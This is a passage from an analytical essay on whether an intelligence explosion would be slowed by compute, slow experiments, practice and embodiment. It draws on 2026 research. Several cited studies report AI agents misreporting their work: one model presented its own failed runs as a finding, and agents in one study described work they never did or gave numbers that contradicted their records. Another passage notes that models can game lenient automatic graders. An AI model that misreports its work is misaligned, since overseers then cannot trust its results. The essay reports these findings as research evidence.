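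Later evidence makes the assumption look doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90 percent into experiments. On that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training, not a third as much. The error would not matter if the ratio were off by the same factor every year, but nobody has shown that it was. Together, the two estimates are compatible with both almost no bottleneck and a complete one.

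Even a complete bottleneck would tie progress to the supply of chips, which is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold each year. At that rate it would be about 150,000 times larger after ten years. Laboratories can also spend the revenue from better AI on more chips, which helps loosen the bottleneck. But this growth cannot continue for long at the same pace, because it needs a rising share of the world's electricity and capital. Data centers also need local consent, and opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

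### An older argument about hardware and data

Concern about these two inputs is older than today's language models. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) raised it as an objection to Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion, in which the growth of intelligence equals the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Benthall argued that getting more intelligent includes getting better at prediction, and asked how far a system could improve its predictions by changing only itself.

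A system could improve its calculations only until they were perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allowed. It could not intelligently improve its prior, the beliefs it holds before it sees any data, because without data it has no grounds for preferring different ones. Further improvement would require faster hardware and better data, both of which it must get from the outside world. If these become harder to get as the system improves, recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further, rises. Benthall showed that if recalcitrance and the effort put into improvement both rise in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear.

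He called this "not a decisive argument", and later evidence has exposed a gap in it. Hardware limits hold a system back only when it is close to them, and AI software was far from them. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A great deal of improvement was therefore possible before software reached the kind of limit Benthall described. But people did much of that research, with more computing power each year, so the figure does not show that AI could have done the same by modifying itself.

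Benthall was right that hardware and data would matter, but his argument is about a system that works on itself in isolation. An AI developer can buy chips and collect data. Relying on these makes progress slower and more expensive than pure self-modification would be, but superintelligence could still arrive slowly.

### How the bottleneck can move

The bottleneck formula treats the automated share of research as fixed, but AI developers are trying to raise it. If AI does automated tasks 100 times faster (s = 100), going from 50 to 90 percent automation raises the overall speed-up from 2 to 9.2, and going from 90 to 99 percent raises it to 50. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. A laboratory could therefore automate half its work, see research go only twice as fast, and still speed up enormously later. But a few tasks that AI can't automate would be enough to prevent this, and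 the tasks that remain are likely to be the hardest to automate.

AI is also automating more tasks in other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and web applications, well enough for a paying client to accept. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system completed 2.5 percent of projects when the index first appeared, and Anthropic's Fable 5 has since completed 15.8 percent. The testers also upgraded the software around the newer models, which may explain some of the rise. The index does not cover AI research, and AI still cannot complete most of its projects.

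AI might also get more out of each chip by testing ideas on small models. If researchers could predict a method's full-scale performance from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving of this kind does not change whether an explosion occurs. The supply of experiments would still be limited, so researchers would reach the same bottleneck later. To remove that bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

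Some evidence suggests that small experiments miss important improvements. In one analysis that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some methods apparently help only at large scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping altogether once they had advanced too far for the available computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less discouraging explanation, which is that researchers looked for methods suited to more chips because they expected to have more every year. With a fixed number of chips, they might have found different methods.

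### What researchers measured in 2026

AI tools increase coding activity more than they increase the output of finished software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared developers who adopted AI tools with developers who did not. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent and the number of software releases by 30 percent. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

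Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same research, reports a sample of 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. With AI agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741 percent, but pull requests (proposed changes to a program) rose by only 65 percent and releases by only 20 percent. The researchers estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces early in the process and the human work that follows. A value below 1 means that the human work limits total output, however much code AI writes.

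The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of how much faster coding could increase releases. If coding runs 2.8 times faster and releases rise 1.3-fold, coding accounts for about 36 percent of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases only about 1.56-fold, unless AI also took over some of the other work.

One of those other jobs is checking the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares early adopters of AI tools with firms that had not yet adopted them, using 300 million activity records from 718 firms that adopted at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output rose by less. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. AI had added to the work people still had to do, an effect the bottleneck formula leaves out.

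Commercial software is only a stand-in for AI research, where the later stages include experiments and evaluation. The research group Epoch AI ran a closer test, using tasks from its own work. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

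Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or returned it for revision, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that AI has automated 65 percent of the job. A person still has to find and fix the mistakes. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A laboratory that relied on such results could learn less from its experiments even if it ran them faster.

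Epoch published another round of the test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capability. But Epoch now partly automates one step of its work, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try.

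The AI laboratories report much larger effects, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of their figures. Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and each engineer merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on deciding what to do next in AI research, the models it released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July.

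These figures show that laboratories are using AI much more, but they are poor measures of research progress. In the study of developers, lines of code rose by 741 percent, while releases rose by 20 percent. OpenAI's 100-fold increase could have started from a very small share. People are also unreliable judges of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues consider Anthropic's fourfold estimate very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, put the gain at between 1.4 and 2 times.

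METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of self-assessment by using a randomized experiment. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and METR assigned each of them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more with at least one piece of AI research. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and that task had a clear measure of success, which much research lacks.

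### Lasting acceleration or one-off gain

Research can speed up without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. This requires r to be above 1 in the growth equation. A laboratory that automates 90 percent of its work and then stops automating can run nine times faster indefinitely without meeting that condition.

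Other gains have a hard limit. If a program uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, no amount of AI research can do more than double its speed. Similarly, if training depends on two processes that each account for half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency will rise quickly at first but can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call a rapid rise that then levels off a "growth spurt". They think growth spurts are very likely because AI will help with some parts of building a model more than others.

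They also roughly estimate whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Historically, each extra point on the index has taken roughly 15 percent more training computation, or an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency grow at the same rate, both tripling every year. The feedback can then sustain itself only if a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

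Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold productivity estimate is correct and AI gave no benefit at the start, productivity rose only about 9 percent per point. METR's survey range of 1.4 to 2 times would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

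The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. In a newer estimate, algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. But research effort has probably grown faster too, because the laboratories now use much more AI, and that would push the threshold back up. Without better data from the laboratories, the calculation can't settle whether the feedback is above or below the threshold.

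Repeated experiments like METR's could show whether AI has brought only a one-off gain in research productivity. If it has, each new model will add less to productivity than the last, relative to its gain in capability. A 1.8-fold gain would pass the 15 percent threshold if the two models were less than about four points apart on the index, but only if all of AI research sped up as much as that one task did.

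Experiments could also separate the effect of AI from that of more chips, since laboratories have been adding both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If twice the researchers would achieve little without more chips, then adding AI researchers will not keep progress accelerating for long.

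AI progress could keep accelerating for years in work where a computer can check the result, such as coding and mathematics, while judgment about which problems are worth studying improves slowly. Superintelligence requires both, so its arrival would depend on the slower one unless progress in checkable work also improved judgment. Cunningham and colleagues think it might, for example if an AI working only to improve its test scores discovered how to learn new skills from very little data.

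## Experiments and practical experience that take calendar time

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments on AI models, but they don't make cells divide or patients recover faster. Some critics of the intelligence explosion argue that even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of its experiments. Others argue that AI can't become superintelligent in most fields until it has practiced in them, which would delay superintelligence itself.

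### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in late 2008 that thought alone solves few problems. His essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, criticizes a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it works out how to design artificial proteins and emails orders to laboratories that make them. In two days the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly imagined such an AI appearing on February 12, 2045, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

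Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He calls the belief that clever enough thinking will solve a problem "thinkism". He argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because too much of the necessary data is missing. Getting that data requires more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. A simulated cell can run fast, but researchers have to check it against real cells, which still grow and age at their normal speed.

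Kelly's argument is about the rate of progress. He has no doubt that a superintelligent AI would speed up science. He sees nothing in physics or the mind that rules out a machine as smart as people, and he thinks smarter machines are probably possible too, perhaps long before 2045.

Most of his argument is about what happens after superintelligence exists. For example, a cure for cancer could take decades even if superintelligence appeared overnight. The argument is a reason to expect superintelligence itself to arrive slowly only if building it also requires slow experiments, as developing better chips might.

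The argument that experiments will slow AI down is also weaker in fields that don't need them, such as mathematics. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes AI solving extremely complex open mathematical problems "at a remarkable clip". Protein folding is an intermediate case. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the protein shapes in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, but it had learned from shapes that experimenters had spent decades determining.

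### Two replies to the problem of slow experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), an unsigned reply to Kelly, argues that people often have the information they need long before they use it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century. A more intelligent reader of today's research might find similar missed opportunities. The reply adds that people can sometimes recognize things from very little data. In one study, half the participants identified Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels.

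The history shows that ingenuity has sometimes been what was missing. It doesn't show how many discoveries could still be made from existing data, since we can recognize a missed opportunity only after someone has found it. The Napoleon example is less convincing because the participants had seen his portrait, and a scientist studying an unknown mechanism has no such memory.

*Think Twice* also lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more information from less material, run many at once, and choose better ones. Its best example is a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 nanoliters of each, so a library of a million compounds takes 652 rounds of testing instead of a million. *Think Twice* accepts that physical experiments would still have to confirm any simulation, so it disagrees with Kelly mainly about how many are needed and how long they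 take.

Another example is the Second World War, when innovation ran three or four times faster than before, by the reply's rough guess. That guess is generous, because British radar stations and the first jet aircraft were both working before the war began. Even if it is right, a fourfold acceleration is compatible with Kelly's argument.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) discusses the experiments an AI would need in order to improve itself. If an AI wanted to run on faster hardware, it would have to set up a hardware laboratory, where some experiments might be slow and impossible to split into parts that run at the same time. But the two AI researchers point out that an experiment may look slow only because nobody has thought of a quicker one. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might learn the same thing from a set of very small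 experiments.

In their main argument, Loosemore and Goertzel say that companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, but not that nature is too slow. More scientists would therefore speed up research, partly by inventing faster experiments. It would be a strange coincidence, they argue, if science had reached the limit of its supply of talent and the physical limit on experiments at the same time. They conclude that the physical limit is further off and is unlikely to stop AI from rising from the human level to 1,000 times that level.

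The argument is good evidence that more intelligence would help now, but much weaker evidence that a thousandfold gain is within reach, because the speed of experiments can become the limit once intelligence no longer is. By the bottleneck formula, a project that is 90 percent thinking and 10 percent waiting for experiments can never run more than ten times faster unless AI also shortens the waiting. Loosemore and Goertzel expect that it would, but they admit that nobody can know this in advance. They later suggest that such an AI might bring a thousand years of science in one year, but they assume that the speed of experiments doesn't become a significant factor, and Kelly's whole argument is that it does.

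They also use the word "explosion" loosely. They would call even a century-long climb to 1,000 times the human level an explosion "of sorts". Their conclusion is therefore compatible with slow arrival, and they disagree with Kelly less than their title suggests.

### What a drug trial can do in parallel

How much AI could speed up experiments depends on which of them need the results of earlier ones. Researchers usually test a new drug in three phases before it reaches the market. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. Researchers can't design phase 2 properly until they know a safe dose from phase 1.

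Some of the work within a phase can happen at the same time. Suppose phase 3 needs 1,000 patients, each hospital can recruit five a month, and doctors must follow every patient for two years.

| Hospitals | Months to recruit | Months of follow-up for the last patient | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 100 | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 24 | 24.2 |

Increasing the number of hospitals from 10 to 100 saves a year and a half, but increasing it to 1,000 saves less than two months more, because with 100, follow-up already takes up almost all the time.

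If phases 1 and 2 take a year each, the trial with 100 hospitals takes 50 months from start to finish. Suppose each candidate drug has a 10 percent chance of success, independent of the others. A company that tests them one at a time needs ten attempts on average, or about 42 years. A company with enough money to test 44 at once has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that works within 50 months.

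That only works if the candidates are ready at the start. If researchers have to learn from one drug's failure how to design the next, and success takes five rounds, they will need about 21 years no matter how many drugs they test in each round. The minimum time is the number of rounds that must run in sequence multiplied by the length of each round.

A superintelligence might choose better candidates and succeed in two rounds instead of five. It might also shorten a round by measuring an early sign of success, such as tumor size, instead of waiting to see who survives. But someone first has to establish that the early sign predicts the outcome, which requires a full follow-up of at least one set of patients.

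Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives an extreme case, in which AI might need to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow aging. It would take that long if the trial followed young adults into old age. A large trial of 70-year-olds could show a difference in death rates within a few years, although it would provide little evidence about the benefit of starting treatment at 20. Choosing the question well can make a slow experiment much shorter, though the answer is sometimes less complete.

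Clinical trials are slow because of regulation as well as biology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that trials could hold back AI's benefits to medicine, because regulations and safety risks make them take years. But they treat this as the starting point of the analysis, and ask what obstacles there are to testing drugs in computer simulations and how regulators could work differently. Society could remove some of the delay, but not the time bodies take to respond to treatment.

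### Reed's argument that skill needs practice

Kelly starts from a superintelligence that already exists. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, argues that slow contact with the world would also delay its creation. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay from May, accepts for the sake of argument that AI will automate AI research completely. He denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. His argument has five steps:

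1. AI can't get good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practice most things.
3. More efficient learning won't solve this, because in most cases the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data won't solve it either.
5. AI can therefore become superintelligent in most fields only by working throughout the economy.

Reed bases the first step on how uneven AI's abilities are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practice law, and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also notes that developers rely heavily on training environments to add new skills. In these environments, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. One company that builds them describes an engineer spending a week on each one to correct a single failure in a leading model. Reed suggests that developers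 would not have to do this so often if models carried skills over easily from one field to another.

For the second and third steps, Reed contrasts coding with other work. The internet is full of code, which is the finished product of coding, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions, commentary and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would get more out of each game, but that doesn't help if there are no games to learn from. He is fairly confident, for example, that no AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would contribute most to Ukraine's war effort.

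Reed gives two reasons for the fourth step. First, an AI cut off from the real outcome can't tell whether it is getting better. On SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. If an AI trained itself against such tests, its scores would improve more than its work. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and it gives the essay its title. Second, some information doesn't exist until people react to something. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so a simulation can't contain their preferences in advance. Reed associates this point with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

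Reed also considers an AI that learns on the job, as people do, and so would not need to know everything before it left the data center. He replies that its developers would have to compare learning methods to find a good one, and that they could not do this without a varied set of real problems.

Reed writes that none of this makes superintelligence impossible. He expects it to arrive later and differently than people now forecast, and he thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years.

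His argument makes a convincing case that AI needs some contact with the world, but it doesn't show how much. A new employee also starts without any record of having done the job, and usually becomes competent within months. If an AI could learn as quickly, a few months in each occupation might be enough. Its copies could also pool what they learned, so 10,000 copies that worked for a month would have more than 800 years of experience between them.

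Pooling experience has the same limit as a drug trial. If each of those 10,000 copies ran a company for a month, they would learn a great deal about hiring and pricing, but none would find out how a decision turned out ten years later. The slowdown Reed describes is therefore strongest in work where results come slowly, such as long-term investment or diplomacy, and much weaker where customers respond within a day.

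Commercial incentives also shorten this delay to some extent, because AI companies already want to sell their products. One commenter on Reed's essay expected companies to begin with the industries where deployment is easiest, and models to become more general in the process. Each sale could then bring in data for the next model, if customers agreed to share it.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who co-wrote *Rebooting the Singularity*, thinks AI could learn how to learn without practicing every job. In his argument, as Transformer describes it, AI would first automate its own research, then train in digital environments and on synthetic data. If it quickly learned to practice law, play Pokémon and predict which drugs will work, it would probably have found a method of learning that carries over to other fields. It would then need only a little real-world data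 to confirm that the method works there too.

Davidson argues that such a method can exist because people already have one. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, needed to train its cars. He also expects money to help, telling Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

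Reed answered that AI research itself depends on skills people learn through experience, such as choosing what to study, running enormous computing clusters and manufacturing chips. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. He suspects that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and narrated their work, AI developers would need months of recordings to begin with, their first attempt to use them would fail, and small delays like these would add several years. He also thinks automated researchers would be worse at inventing new approaches to AI than at most other research, and Davidson's efficient learning method would probably be such an approach.

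Reed has some support from Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that makes training environments for leading AI developers. McIntyre told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. His company is training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and few people are very good at carrying out such attacks.

The example of the teenage driver is not enough to support Davidson's argument. It shows that efficient learning is possible, but evolution and sixteen years of seeing and moving came before the first driving lesson, and the example gives no reason to think AI researchers could find an equivalent in months. But Reed seems to overstate how much real-world data they would need. Researchers can find out whether a method learns new jobs quickly by testing it on a sample of jobs it has never tried, which takes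 far less data than training a model separately for every job in the economy.

Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mostly about timing. One side thinks that once AI automates its own research, it could begin to transform the world within months, while the other thinks the necessary advances might then take five years, 20, or longer. Even the skeptical estimates are usually shorter than the centuries that some defenders of slow arrival allow for.

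### What self-driving cars took

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses self-driving cars as an example. As Transformer summarizes the comparison, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself for four hours. Self-driving cars have also improved through repeated trials, but they have taken decades because safety and practical considerations limit how fast each round can go.

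AlphaZero had advantages that a self-driving car lacks. The rules of chess gave it a perfect simulation, every game ended with a clear result, and it could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. A self-driving car has to deal with other drivers, whose behavior no rulebook describes, and a serious mistake can kill someone.

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and it took eleven years to open rides without a human driver to the general public, in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was open to the public in 14 cities by early September 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator's data cited in *Waymo's California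 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The same article reports that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive.

Waymo's software was slow to learn to drive, but it did not have to start again in every city. In late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, spread across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Once software has learned to drive, it can run in any suitable car, although Waymo still has to buy the cars, test them locally and satisfy regulators.

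The history of self-driving cars supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about speed. It doesn't suggest a limit on what AI can learn, because the cars did eventually learn to drive without a person at the wheel. It is also a poor guide to how long AI will take to learn other skills. A badly drafted contract does less harm than a crash, and a lawyer can correct it before anyone signs, so AI can practice on real legal work much sooner than a car could practice on real streets.

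Suppose, pessimistically, that AI needed 15 years of practice in each of 20 industries. Developers would need 300 years if they took on the industries one after another, but only 15 if they took them on together. Reed suggests that AI laboratories might conquer industries one by one, but he is describing a business strategy, and a rival could start on the next industry immediately. The need for practice can explain a delay of decades, but it could explain a delay of centuries only if AI had to complete a long series of stages and could not begin one before finishing the one before it.

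### Checkable and open-ended work in 2026

If Reed is right, AI should improve fastest at work where a computer can check the answer, since the practice can happen entirely inside a data center. It should improve more slowly at open-ended work, where success depends on judgment or takes a long time to confirm. Results from 2026 mostly show this pattern but don't establish its cause.

In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and on its original chart the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks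 that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of that question. The researchers gave an AI agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished research papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The people who had written each unpublished paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the work closely, and the agent could not look up their findings.

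The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions similar to the human researchers', but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own AI reviewers had never recommended acceptance. When those reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of changing the approach. A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

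Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that the graders knew an AI had written them, and that the graders may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also appeared since. But other tests point the same way. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine leading agents write 135 follow-up papers on problems supplied by scientists at American national laboratories. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which agents achieved at most 15 percent of the gains from a training method that people had invented.

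These failures seem to come from a lack of experience. Researchers learn when to abandon a dead end, or when a result is worth publishing, by working on projects over months and years. But developers might teach AI the same lessons with longer simulated projects, and then it would not need to work throughout the economy to learn them.

The division between checkable and open-ended work is also less tidy than Reed's argument suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. It should be possible to test much of that code automatically, so a task can be checkable and still be hard for AI. In political science, Hall and Myers found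 that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing a study also takes judgment, which suggests that AI can already exercise some kinds of judgment.

Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) replies to arguments of this kind that AI can be worse at some tasks without improving at them slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. GPT-5.4 completed none of one set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent by November. He also projects that models will match experts on a benchmark for rating philosophical arguments in the first half of 2028.

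Both can be right. Suppose AI can handle one-hour tasks of both kinds today, and the task length it can handle doubles every four months for checkable tasks and every eight months for open-ended ones. After 40 months, it can handle checkable tasks of about 1,000 hours but open-ended tasks of only 32. The gap keeps growing, but open-ended tasks also reach 1,000 hours 40 months later. A widening gap counts against the expectation that AI will become superhuman at everything at once, but it can mean a delay of only a few years.

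The real rate of progress on open-ended work is uncertain, and benchmarks can exaggerate it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the projected task length is 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. The length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. At a steady exponential rate, closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, which is 20 months if the length doubles every four months and ten years if it doubles every two years.

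Reed and Davidson make different predictions about skills that AI has had no chance to practice. The legal results aren't enough to tell who is right, because spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and models may have improved through the kind of deployment Reed has in mind. The philosophical benchmark is a slightly better test because few customers pay for judgments about decision theory. Steady improvement there is some evidence that skills carry over from other fields, unless developers have been training their models on similar arguments.

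## Embodied learning: a limit on speed or on ability?

Reed's AI has to practice in the economy, but it could do much of this through a screen. Other critics think a mind becomes intelligent only through embodied learning, which means sensing and acting through a body in a physical and social world. On this view, it needs a childhood and a culture as well as a body. If these critics are right, a system that only runs calculations in a data center will never become superintelligent.

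### Minds that have to grow up

In a commentary on Chalmers's original paper, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen compared an AI that improves itself in isolation to a brain in a vat. He argued that intelligence comes from a rich and constant exchange between a body and its surroundings, so a closed system cannot develop it. He also argued that without values, a system would lack a resource it needs, and an intelligence explosion would slow down and level off. Chalmers calls this point intriguing. Heylighen does expect superhuman intelligence, but from a network of people and machines.

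The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, is more concerned with time. Animal brains and bodies evolved together, so he thinks engineers will have to design a robot's body and mind together, which nobody knows how to do yet. He thinks a human-equivalent AI would then need to learn and generalize like a toddler, who discovers that wooden blocks can be stacked, banged together to make a noise, or stood on to reach a bookshelf. This learning would probably happen "over the course of some years". Winfield was answering predictions that robots would outsmart people by 2029. Even if someone had already built a robot with the right potential, he says, it might not have had time to reach adult intelligence by then.

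Chollet, who also made the friction argument, argues that intelligence can grow only if the mind, the body and the environment develop together. He rejects the idea of a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve without changing its situation, and compares tuning the brain alone to speeding up one conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. MIRI quotes two of his examples. A human brain in the body of an octopus might never learn to use the eight limbs, because it has built-in expectations of hands, a mouth and moving eyes. Children who grow up in the wild, away from other people, don't develop human intelligence and can't learn language later.

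Winfield's robot needs years to learn, which is a limit on speed. Heylighen's brain in a vat can't become intelligent at all, but that limit applies only while it is in the vat. Chollet comes closest to arguing for a ceiling on ability, because he thinks the environment puts "a hard limit" on how intelligent any individual can be.

### A body and surroundings for a machine

Chalmers allows that intelligence may depend on a body and a culture, but he says AI developers can supply both. They can put the AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. His argument doesn't assume that intelligence is only information processing, so it applies equally to a machine that learns through a body. Similarly, he replies to Heylighen that if values require rich surroundings, an AI that has such surroundings can acquire values.

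This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't become intelligent, since people are also physical systems and get their abilities from a physical world. But it leaves open how long the learning will take. Chalmers allows an extra century for embodiment, which he calls a seat-of-the-pants estimate. A robot that learns among people may have to learn at the pace of human life.

A simulated childhood could run faster, but it might use an enormous amount of energy. Winfield estimates that simulating the nervous system of a tiny worm, with 302 neurons, takes about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times what the living worm uses. He suggests that simulating something as complex as a human brain could take between 10 billion and a trillion times as much energy as simulating the worm. That comes to between 25 megawatts and 2.5 gigawatts for one person. Even at the lower figure, a simulated village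 of 100 people would need as much electricity as two large nuclear reactors produce. But a learner's neighbors only need to behave convincingly, which doesn't require simulating their neurons, and language models can already provide some of that behavior with much less energy.

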